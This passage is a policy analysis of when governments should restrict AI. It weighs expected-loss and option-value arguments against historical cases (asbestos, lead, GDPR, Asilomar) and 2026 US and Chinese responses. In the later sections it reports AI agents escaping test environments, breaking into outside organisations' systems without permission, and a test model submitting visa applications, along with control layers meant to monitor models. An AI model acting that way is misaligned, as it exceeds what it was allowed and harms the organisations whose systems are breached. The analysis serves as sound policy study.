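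The choice of cases is at least as serious a problem. Most of the 88 came from a handful of writers, several of them critics of regulation. Four out of 88 is therefore the share of alleged false alarms that met a demanding test, and nobody knows what share of all precautionary rules would meet it. The definition also excludes rules that were much too strict for a real but minor risk, which are one of critics' main complaints. It also excludes scares in which the public acted but regulators did not, such as when British parents refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because of a mistaken link to autism. That was a harmful false alarm by any ordinary standard.

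The study is still useful for rebutting claims that regulators have imposed many foolish bans, since many of the hazards usually cited turned out to be real or remain unresolved. It provides little evidence about AI catastrophe, because regulators could usually investigate a chemical or a virus that already existed.

### Scoring forecasts of harm

Forecasts that name a harm, a date and a probability, and whose outcomes are judged independently, would be better evidence of whether large-scale AI harms can be foreseen. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) came close to making such a forecast in November 2026, when it said it was "highly likely" that AI-powered malware would feature in a ransomware attack on the country's critical infrastructure by 2028. To score this forecast, someone would have to decide in advance what counts as "AI-powered" malware and whether "by 2028" includes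 that year.

The usual way to score a probability forecast is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave the event an 85% chance would score 0.02 if it happened and 0.72 if it did not. One who gave it a 30% chance would score 0.49 if it happened and 0.09 if it did not.

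The outcome of one forecasting question proves very little about who is better at foreseeing AI harms, but the outcomes of 30 could be strong evidence. Suppose that worried experts give each of 30 unrelated harms a 12% chance of happening within three years, and sceptics give each a 2% chance. The chance that none of them happens is then about 55% if the sceptics are right and about 2% if the experts are right, so that result would be strong evidence for the sceptics. Three or four harms would be strong evidence for the experts. In practice the harms would be related, since one advance in AI could cause several at once, so a real test would need more than 30 questions.

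Nobody can score a forecast of extinction in time to use it, but researchers can score forecasts of smaller harms that might come first, such as a cyberattack that causes $1 billion of damage or an AI system that stays outside its developer's control for a week. The Forecasting Research Institute's recurring survey of experts' forecasts about AI reached its fifth round in February 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. Researchers will then be able to test whether forecasters' accuracy over eight years correlates with their views of the long-term risk, which their accuracy over two or three years did not.

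A forecaster who gives a useful warning can also get a bad score, because the government may believe the warning and prevent the harm. Organisers can reduce this problem by asking for two probabilities of the harm, one if the government adopts a named measure and one if it does not, and scoring only the probability whose condition comes true.

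## What it costs to act too early or too late

To decide whether to act on a forecast, government officials also need to know what they would lose by acting too early or too late. Rough measurements of both kinds of mistake exist for other technologies, but they apply imperfectly to AI.

### The expected-loss rule

On average, a restriction is worth its cost if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of the harm, *r* is the share of it that the restriction would prevent, *L* is the size of the loss and *C* is what the restriction costs. Suppose that an AI disaster would cost 100, and that a restriction would cost 2 and prevent 60% of the loss. The restriction saves 60 if the danger is real, so it is worth having if *p* is above 2/60, or about 3.3%.

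This rule treats a loss of 100 as a hundred times as bad as a loss of 1, which people who accept the ruin argument would dispute. It also leaves out the option of acting later, with better information.

The economists Arrow and Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) why it matters whether a decision can be undone. If a government floods a valley for a dam, it can't get the valley back, but if it leaves the valley alone, it can still build the dam later. When people expect to learn more about what the valley is worth, leaving it alone has extra value, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Economists usually call this quasi-option value, and "option value" in the AI debate generally means the same thing.

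Option value can favour either side of that debate. Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, which is a reason to hold back a release. But the OECD points out that a policy may also do irreversible harm. If a strict law drives AI companies abroad, they might not come back after the government repeals it, so governments also have a reason to wait before passing one.

### A worked example

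Suppose the loss is still 100, the restriction still costs 2, and everyone will learn before the harm occurs whether the danger is real. The government can restrict now, or it can wait and restrict only if the danger is real. Late action prevents only 30% of the loss, because by then the technology has spread. The government could also spend 0.3 on information, such as incident reports and staff who can test models. With that preparation, late action would prevent 50% of the loss.

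| | What the government pays | Share of the loss prevented | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Restrict now** | 2 in every case | 60% | 2 + 40*p* |
| **Wait** | 2 only if the danger is real | 30% | 72*p* |
| **Inform first** | 0.3 now, and 2 more only if the danger is real | 50% | 0.3 + 52*p* |

The 72 in the second row is the 2 that late action costs plus the 70 that it fails to prevent. Waiting is best if *p* is below 1.5%, where 72*p* equals 0.3 + 52*p*. Informing first is best between 1.5% and about 14.2%, where 0.3 + 52*p* equals 2 + 40*p*. Restricting now is best above 14.2%.

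| Probability of the harm | Restrict now | Wait | Inform first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 2.4 | **0.7** | 0.8 |
| **5%** | 4.0 | 3.6 | **2.9** |
| **10%** | 6.0 | 7.2 | **5.5** |
| **20%** | **10.0** | 14.4 | 10.7 |

The advantage of delay comes entirely from learning. If the government learned nothing, it would incur the loss from late action whether or not the danger was real. Its expected loss would be 2 + 70*p*, which is always higher than the expected loss from restricting now.

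In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was about 2% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts. In this example, informing first is the best policy at both probabilities, so the two groups should support it even though their estimates differ sixfold. That would support the case for radical optionality, but the result depends on the example's invented numbers.

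### Which assumptions matter

Changing one assumption at a time shows how fragile the result is.

| Change to the example | Informing first is best | Restricting now is best |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | From 1.5% to 14.2% | Above 14.2% |
| **Information raises late effectiveness only to 40%** | From 3% to 7.7% | Above 7.7% |
| **The truth arrives in time only half the time** | From 3% to 4.7% | Above 4.7% |
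| **Late action is useless** | Never | Above 3.3% |
| **The loss is 1,000 instead of 100** | From 0.15% to 1.7% | Above 1.7% |

Gathering information before acting makes sense only if a warning will arrive before the harm, while the government can still respond. This approach is reasonable for cyberattacks, where defenders can learn from many small incidents. It is much less reasonable for a permanent loss of control, where the first clear evidence might be the disaster itself. A government could sensibly gather information about cyberattacks while restricting systems that pose a risk of permanent loss of control.

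The size of the loss matters just as much. With a loss of 1,000, restricting now is the better choice even at the superforecasters' 2%. Someone who counts all the people who would never be born after an extinction will use a far larger loss, and the range for informing first then almost disappears. But a larger loss also makes it more important to get *r* right, because a restriction that prevents nothing isn't worth having at any probability.

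### Learning by using and learning by waiting

In the example, people learn the truth without having to do anything. In practice, they learn about AI partly by using it, and a restriction can slow that learning. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both ways of learning. Expanding a technology reveals its effects but may commit society to something dangerous. Keeping it at its current scale still reveals some of its effects over time, but delays the benefits.

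In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a regulator oversees a company that may know more than the regulator does. The company also gains more than the public if the technology goes well, or suffers less if it goes badly. They prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best worst-case guarantee. The regulator sets the limit at the speed at which it would expand the technology itself, given what it knows, and adjusts the limit as evidence comes in. The company can choose any speed up to the limit.

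If the company goes slower than the limit, it may have seen something worrying, or it may want to be able to change course if bad news arrives. Since the company is more willing to take risks than the public, a delay it finds worthwhile should suit the public too. Under slightly narrower conditions, the adaptive limit is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never have good reason to abandon partway.

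The proof applies to a single company and a regulator that can observe how far the technology has advanced. A rival abroad would weaken the case for a limit, and Anthropic's disclosure about training below 10²⁶ operations shows how hard it can be to judge a model's capability from outside. The result still supports a cap that officials can raise or lower, rather than a permanent ban or no limit.

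Slowing down can also give safety researchers time to reduce the danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines how much that time is worth. It considers a regulator that promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay no new capability by more than a year, so that a rival cannot catch up. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides. Nobody has measured that amount, which largely determines *r* in the expected-loss rule.

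In Gan's scenario, without new safety knowledge, the final model's danger would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers have to halve it nearly six times. If the company devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the whole reduction would take about 17. The company has 30 months, including 18 at full speed and 12 of permitted delay. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could keep both promises.

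The company can do much of the safety research first and follow its original development path after a delay. Gan assumes that computing power quadruples every year, so a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power for work that would have taken half of it the year before, and it can put the rest into safety. Under one version of this policy, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the policy to work. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

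A one-year delay would leave customers with nothing for the first two years, which few companies could survive, even though the overall loss looks small on these figures. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, a milder version with a 7.5-month pause would lose 4.1% of the five-year value. The 75% figure and most of the other inputs are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan's model is better evidence of how the losses from delay relate to each other than of how large they are.

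### The measured cost of strict rules

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is often cited as a warning about heavy regulation of digital technology. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examines 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. Over a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new apps fell by 47.2%.

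The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps, which suggests that the law prevented successful apps as well as the majority that fail. Using a model of the market, Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they got from apps. They did not estimate the value of the extra privacy.

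Kollnig and Binns, in a reply published by the University of Oxford (2022), argue that Google caused much of the disappearance. Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps on a large scale for the first time, and 116,654 apps vanished in a single day almost two months before the law took effect. Apple's store, which had always required developers to renew their membership, had no comparable drop. Europe also produced less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue, so it is a little surprising that a European law would remove a third of the world's Android apps.

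Given this criticism, the one-third figure is probably much too high, but the criticism does not show that the new requirements did no harm. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These developers were still in business, so their answers may understate the effect.

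The GDPR applied to tiny developers and huge companies alike, whereas California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for large developers, which can easily afford to write a safety framework. The GDPR evidence is therefore a poor guide to laws like SB 53. It is a better guide to rules for everyone who builds a product with AI, which could keep products from being released without anyone knowing what they had missed.

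Restricting a technology can also cause deaths. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi studied the effects of Japan shutting down its nuclear reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Japan burned more fossil fuel instead, which raised electricity prices by as much as 38% in some regions. People used less heating, and more of them died in very cold weather. The economists estimate that the higher prices caused at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population. By their count, that was more than the accident and the evacuation had caused.

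The comparison leaves out any further accident that the shutdown prevented, although preventing one was the shutdown's purpose. It also leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution, and counting those would make the shutdown look worse. Even so, the study is good evidence that officials can do serious harm by considering only the immediate danger.

Japan's shutdown came after an accident and took away electricity that people already depended on. Stopping an AI system that hospitals used every day could be dangerous in the same way. Blocking a model before anyone depends on it would not disrupt an existing service, though it might delay a useful drug. For AI, the Japanese deaths are partly an argument for acting early, because a sudden restriction does more damage once a technology is part of daily life.

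### The measured cost of delay

Asbestos shows the harm that delay can cause. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, trace the warnings back to 1898, when the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that the dust was injuring workers. By 1918 American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers. In 1930 a British government study found lung disease in 66% of those who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos also caused mesothelioma, a cancer that usually kills within a year.

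The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. According to an estimate that Gee and Greenberg cite, a ban in 1965 would have spared about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims and saved 41 billion guilders (about €19 billion) in building and compensation costs. The estimate may be high, because it comes from a 1999 study for Greenpeace Netherlands, which campaigns on such issues. If it is right, a ban in 1965 would have prevented about 65% of the deaths, close to the 60% in the worked example.

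A ban in 1965 would have followed good evidence of harm, so it would not have been precautionary in the strong sense, and even someone who insists on such evidence should have supported it. The Dutch figure therefore counts only the losses from ignoring that evidence and leaves out the losses from waiting for it. Mesothelioma appeared on average about 40 years after a worker first breathed the dust, so people whom the 1964 evidence came too late to protect went on dying for decades.

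Researchers can also observe the benefit of acting sooner. Sweden restricted asbestos from the 1970s and banned most uses in the early 1980s. *Emerging evidence that the ban on asbestos use is reducing the occurrence* (Järvholm and Burdorf, 2015) found that Swedish men born from 1955 to 1979 had 16% of the mesothelioma risk of men born in the 1940s. In 2012 the reduced use of asbestos prevented only about 12 cases among people under 57, but the number should grow as they reach the ages when the disease is most common.

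The first warning about leaded petrol came soon after the product itself. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* recounts that companies began adding lead to motor fuel in 1922, and that later that decade workers at a New Jersey refinery developed convulsions and five died. Companies briefly stopped adding lead, then resumed. In *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimate that Americans alive in 2015 had lost 824 million IQ points to lead, or 2.6 per person, and that those born from 1966 to 1970 had lost an average of 5.9 each.

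This is an estimate of the total harm from childhood exposure to lead, including lead from paint and pipes. McFarland and colleagues also had to infer children's lead levels before 1976 from sales of leaded petrol. But petrol was the main source of exposure from the 1940s to the 1980s, so leaving lead out of it after the deaths in New Jersey would have prevented much of the damage.

No parent could have noticed a loss of two or three IQ points in one child. AI could do similarly diffuse damage, for example if people gradually lost skills or handed over decisions they later wanted back. Waiting would be a poor policy for such harms because there might never be a dramatic incident to respond to. Victims of cyberattacks, by contrast, often find out within days or weeks.

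Lead and asbestos harmed people one at a time, so even a late ban protected everyone not yet exposed. An AI catastrophe that killed most people might leave nobody for a late ban to protect. Delay would therefore probably do more harm with the worst AI risks, if those risks are real, than it did with lead and asbestos. The two cases are not evidence that the AI risks are real, since people remember lead and asbestos because the warnings about them were right.

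Harm from acting too late is easier to count than harm from acting too early, so it is unfair to compare the two by measured harm, which looks larger for delay. While doctors can count people who die of mesothelioma, nobody can count those who died because a restriction stopped someone from inventing a treatment. The *Lancet* argued in 1967 that asbestos could save more lives than it could possibly endanger, partly by preventing fires. It badly underestimated the danger, but it was right to consider the harm a ban might do. That harm would have been smaller than it thought, since substitutes for most uses were available by the 1970s.

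### Whether early rules get revised

An early restriction is less risky if the government can drop it when the danger proves false. If dropping it saves half the cost in the worked example, restricting now becomes the best choice when the probability that the danger is real exceeds about 6.4%, instead of 14.2%. If the restriction instead stays in force long after anybody needs it, and so costs 4 when the danger is false, the threshold rises to about 26%. A government's record of revising rules should therefore affect how willing people are to let it act early.

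Governments have not been very quick to revise or lift precautionary measures. Saccharin was one of the few confirmed false alarms, yet its American warning label lasted from 1977 until Congress repealed the requirement in 2000. Japan restarted the first reactor under its new safety rules in 2015, and ten years later it had restarted only 14 of the 54 it had before the Fukushima accident. The GDPR had applied for about seven years before the European Commission proposed substantial changes to it.

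Rules that are too weak can last just as long. Britain introduced the world's first asbestos dust regulations in 1931, and they stayed largely unaltered until 1969, according to Gee and Greenberg. Inspectors brought only two prosecutions in that time. The 1931 rules covered parts of the manufacturing process but not the people who installed asbestos, who were often at greater risk. The 1969 rules limited dust but took no account of cancer, although most experts had accepted the link between asbestos and mesothelioma five years earlier.

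Strict rules may not survive if an industry fights them. In 1989, the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to phase out most products containing asbestos. A company backed by trade associations successfully challenged the rule in court, as Scientific American's *Asbestos Is Finally Banned in the U.S* reports. The challengers claimed that the rule would save three lives over 13 years at a cost of $128–277 million, or roughly $43–92 million per life. The United States then had only partial bans for more than three decades.

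AI rules have so far changed quickly, mostly toward less regulation. The Biden administration's proposed reporting rule never took effect. In August 2025 Colorado postponed its law on high-risk AI systems before it took effect, and in November the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses by up to 16 months. These cases suggest that AI rules are easy to weaken when they are new. They are weak evidence about what will happen once companies have spent years complying, because some companies may then prefer to keep rules that a new competitor would struggle to meet.

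Legislators can make revision more likely by giving a rule an expiry date, so that it lapses unless they renew it. This ends useless rules that nobody gets round to repealing, but a deadlocked legislature could also let a necessary rule lapse. A compulsory review avoids that risk but is less likely to lead to revision, and it helps only if it covers the parts of the law that fail. California's review of SB 53, for example, leaves out the definition of an incident.

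## What has moved governments, scientists and firms to act

Knowing the best time to act is of little use if the people in charge won't act until serious harm occurs. They might respond to a forecast, to a demonstration, or only to harm. A model that finds thousands of software flaws in a test has demonstrated a dangerous ability, even if nobody has used it to hurt anyone. Advance triggers in particular need institutions that will respond to such demonstrations.

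### Five possible motives

An institution's motives help predict what it will do next. A company that slows down because it thinks its models are dangerous will probably keep to that pace after newspapers lose interest, while one that slows down for good publicity may not.

| Motive | What to expect if it is the main one |
|---|---|
| **Sincere belief in the danger** | Action before any harm, at real cost, even if nobody else follows |
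| **Security competition** | Measures that keep technology from foreign rivals, and reluctance to slow one's own side |
| **Fear of liability** | Careful disclosure of risks, and few promises that a court could enforce |
| **Advantage to incumbents** | Support for rules that burden small competitors more than large ones |
| **Public pressure** | Quick, visible and cheap measures soon after a widely reported incident |

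Several of these motives can favour the same policy. In the standard example, given by the economist Bruce Yandle in 1983, Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists because they disapproved of drinking and the bootleggers because the laws shut their legal competitors for a day. Nobody could tell from the law alone which group got it passed, so the most informative cases are those in which the motives would lead to different actions.

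### Asilomar and mirror life

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents. The cancer researcher Robert Pollack heard about the plan from one of Berg's students and phoned Berg to object that escaped bacteria might carry the virus's genes into people. Berg then postponed the experiment.

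By 1973 other researchers had shown that it was fairly easy to join DNA from different organisms and have bacteria copy it. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or that would join the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that bacteria can copy. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

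About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They replaced the pause on some recombinant DNA experiments, which had lasted about seven months, with precautions that grew stricter with the estimated risk. Researchers would do riskier work in more secure laboratories, with bacteria too weak to survive outside, and would still not attempt a few of the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into guidelines for the research it funded. It began relaxing them within about three years, as experience suggested the risks were lower than feared.

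Nobody had fallen ill from recombinant DNA, so the scientists at Asilomar were acting on a forecast. Their effort began with sincere concern about the risk, since Berg gave up an experiment before the public had heard of the issue. But other motives helped produce the agreement. Many participants resisted restrictions, and became more willing to accept them after lawyers explained one evening that they or their universities could be sued if laboratory workers fell ill. Many also wanted to write the rules before politicians did. That worry was realistic, because in 1976 Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT.

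The 2024 warning about mirror-image bacteria came much further ahead of the danger. All known organisms build their proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and their DNA from "right-handed" sugars. A mirror bacterium would do the reverse. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. It might then spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

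In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), the synthetic biologist Katarzyna Adamala and 37 colleagues estimated that making a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away. They took a strongly precautionary position, asking scientists not to try and funders not to pay for it unless compelling evidence emerged that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Some of them, including Adamala, had hoped to create mirror cells and gave up that goal. The group did not ask anyone to stop making mirror-image molecules, which might become useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

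Sincere belief fits the mirror-life case better than the other motives. There had been no accident, hardly anyone outside the field had heard of the subject, and no company was selling mirror bacteria or facing a lawsuit over them. The scientists also gave up fairly little. Adamala and colleagues abandoned a distant goal but could continue most of their other research, and Berg's generation paused a limited set of experiments for a few months. Neither case shows what scientists would do if the danger were a year away and the research were worth billions to their employers. Berg argued in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists at public institutions should address concerns about a field early, because it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated it.

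When the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in 2023, the leading AI laboratories were already competing companies with products on sale, and they did not pause.

### Washington before the breaches

On 21 May 2026, President Trump was due to sign an executive order to bring in government testing of new AI models, but he rejected it hours before the signing, reportedly after David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, raised concerns. This account comes from *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, which describes the version Trump signed on 2 June as scaled back. But Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) calls the two versions nearly identical.

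The order appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Officials were to design a classified test of models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model could give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Taking part was voluntary, and a clause said this part of the order could not be used to create a mandatory licence.

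Hackers had already used AI agents to break into companies by then, but no agent was publicly known to have done so without a person directing the attack. The order may have been partly a response to those hackers. It was probably also a response to a demonstration by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of unknown software flaws. Security competition would explain the order's contents well, since much of the order concerns defending government networks, and the test covers hacking but not biological weapons or loss of control.

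Ten days later, on 12 June, the government took a much more forceful step when the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic took both offline to comply (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026), so American customers lost access too. Two weeks later the government let more than 100 companies and institutions use Mythos 5 again (South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026). At about the same time, OpenAI said it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. By 1 July the government had agreed to lift the controls on Anthropic (Kelley and DiMolfetta, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, 2026).

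Within a month of disclaiming any power to license models, the administration had taken one company's best models off the market and delayed another's. It reportedly feared that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere would misuse them, which again fits security competition as a motive. Protecting incumbents does not fit, because the measures affected two of the largest developers. The administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic over military contracts, so hostility to the company may have contributed, but that would not explain the request to OpenAI.

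### Washington after the breaches

Over the summer, several companies' models broke into real systems. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Meta disclosed a testing incident of its own, and Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models had reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents escaped again in late September and that the company paused training for a second time.

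*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety concerns months before the models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, people inside the company made a fairly specific forecast and their superiors did not act on it until it came true.

The government finished its voluntary testing framework on 1 August, the last day of the 60 days that the June order had allowed. Agents had breached real companies only weeks earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, but the deadline means that the timing alone does not show the framework was a reaction. The breaches might have changed what officials wrote. Outsiders could not check, because the government did not publish the framework and the official who confirmed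 its completion would not describe the contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

In mid-September Trump was still calling the danger a "hoax" and posting that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that companies could regulate themselves and that with a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China". None of the bills then before Congress seemed to have enough support to pass, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), which also reports both men's remarks.

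Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. They agreed to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
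3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them independently.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties, although Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Amodei called the accord only "a start", and Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

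The summer's incidents clearly influenced the accord, since one of its provisions is that companies make sure their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways. Public pressure explains much of the rest. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and a short pledge with a signing ceremony was quick, visible and easy. At least five of the six signatories had already published safety frameworks, so the internal controls cannot have been much of a concession for them. The companies might also have signed because they thought the controls were a good idea, or because they hoped to head off stricter laws, as many scientists at Asilomar did, and the accord would have been much the same under any of these three motives.

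Trump also created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump's AI task force starts work* (Stan, 2026) reports that it adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" of incidents "will not be tolerated", and one of the leaders was to build a system for reporting breaches early. They also commissioned a study of AI's risks from the President's science advisers. They discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting.

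The September accord had no dates. On 3 December the White House published some, which Stan (2026) lists in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*:

| Deadline | What each of the six companies has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| **31 December 2026** | Form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| **31 January 2027** | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

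The accord is easier to check because it sets deadlines, such as 1 January for companies to have an auditor. But it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, and a company that misses a deadline faces only embarrassment. The announcement came a day after members of Congress released the draft SAFE AI Act, which would set binding standards. The White House may have wanted to show that a law was unnecessary, or the task force may have just reached that stage of its work.

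The American sequence does not quite fit the common claim that governments regulate only after a disaster. The one measure that compelled an AI company to act came in June, before the breaches became public, and the breaches led to a pledge, a task force and some dates. Security competition can explain both the June measure and the mild response to the breaches, since export controls keep a capability away from foreigners, while strict safety rules would slow American companies. Trump's dislike of regulation and the influence of advisers such as Sacks would also explain the mild response. The public record does not show which of these mattered more.

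### China's moves in November

On 3 November China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). It warned that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

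The essay makes it harder to argue that Chinese officials dismiss these risks and would ignore any proposal for mutual limits, but it is weaker evidence that they will accept such limits. A party journal can publish a warning without any Chinese laboratory slowing down, and the warning helps China diplomatically by presenting it as a responsible power while the American president opposes strict regulation. The essay could reflect either a sincere fear of losing control of AI or mainly a desire for influence over international rules.

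China's earlier rules suggest a motive missing from the list above, which is protecting the government's own authority. Since August 2023 China has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering the public generative AI that could sway opinion. The rules were anticipatory, since they came before the technology had done much damage, but they deal largely with political content, the risk the government cared about most. The planned laws would suggest real concern about advanced AI if, rather than adding more rules about content, they limited how fast Chinese companies may develop models or required tests for loss of control before release, because either would hold back China's own industry.

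### Company leaders and the call to slow down

In June 2026, before the summer's breaches, Amodei wrote that "the risks are clearly here" and called for binding regulation of frontier models, similar to that for aircraft, with compulsory technical testing. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), dated 12 September, went further and argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. One reason he gave was the speed of AI progress since about the summer.

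By that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed, as Parekh (2026) recounts in *'All Together Now' in AI*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had dissented two days earlier. Nvidia sells chips to most of these companies and would probably lose money if they slowed down. Huang signed the White House accord later that month, but it contains no request to slow down.

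It is hard to say what prompted the September essay. The breaches and the fast progress were both reasons for concern. The essay also appeared days after an Anthropic employee quit over safety, according to a New York Times report that Slashdot reposted as *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public. But Amodei had been asking for binding rules since June, so the September events cannot fully explain the essay.

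The companies' sacrifices are better evidence than their written statements. OpenAI lost time by pausing training twice, but both pauses followed an escape. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also said that OpenAI would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", though it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors instead. On the day of the accord, OpenAI launched a range of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent.

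A company that slows down alone may only hand the lead to a rival. If all the leaders want to slow down but none dares go first, they will behave exactly as if none of them wanted to, so a company's failure to slow down does not prove that its leaders are insincere. In July, senior staff from several laboratories signed a statement describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asking the government to support a global effort. The same problem led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause.

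Some critics think the leaders should go much further. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily. It also called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because Amodei believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is far shorter than that, so Lifland wants the United States to pause soon and try to negotiate an international deal. The two disagree about how long alignment will take and whether China would cooperate, so Amodei could be sincere and still reject a pause.

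### Whether large firms benefit

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when it called for a slowdown. It had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. If every company slows down equally, the leading company keeps its lead. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself.

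Advantage to incumbents explains Anthropic's support better than its rivals' support. According to Karpf, OpenAI, Google and xAI were behind. A company in that position would normally want to catch up. Their support makes more commercial sense if they are worried about competition from smaller firms and developers of free models, whom strict rules might keep out. Belief in the danger also explains their support. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or shaping regulation to suit itself.

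Small firms had a more specific grievance about the government's secret testing framework. Stan (2026) reports in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* that the White House showed the framework to selected technology companies in August but generally left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish it. They argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories and leaves everyone else unaware of what the framework contains.

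A small developer that does not know how the testing process works cannot prepare for it. This could matter even though the tests are voluntary, because banks, hospitals and defence contractors may prefer a model that the government has examined, as Tech Times points out in *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

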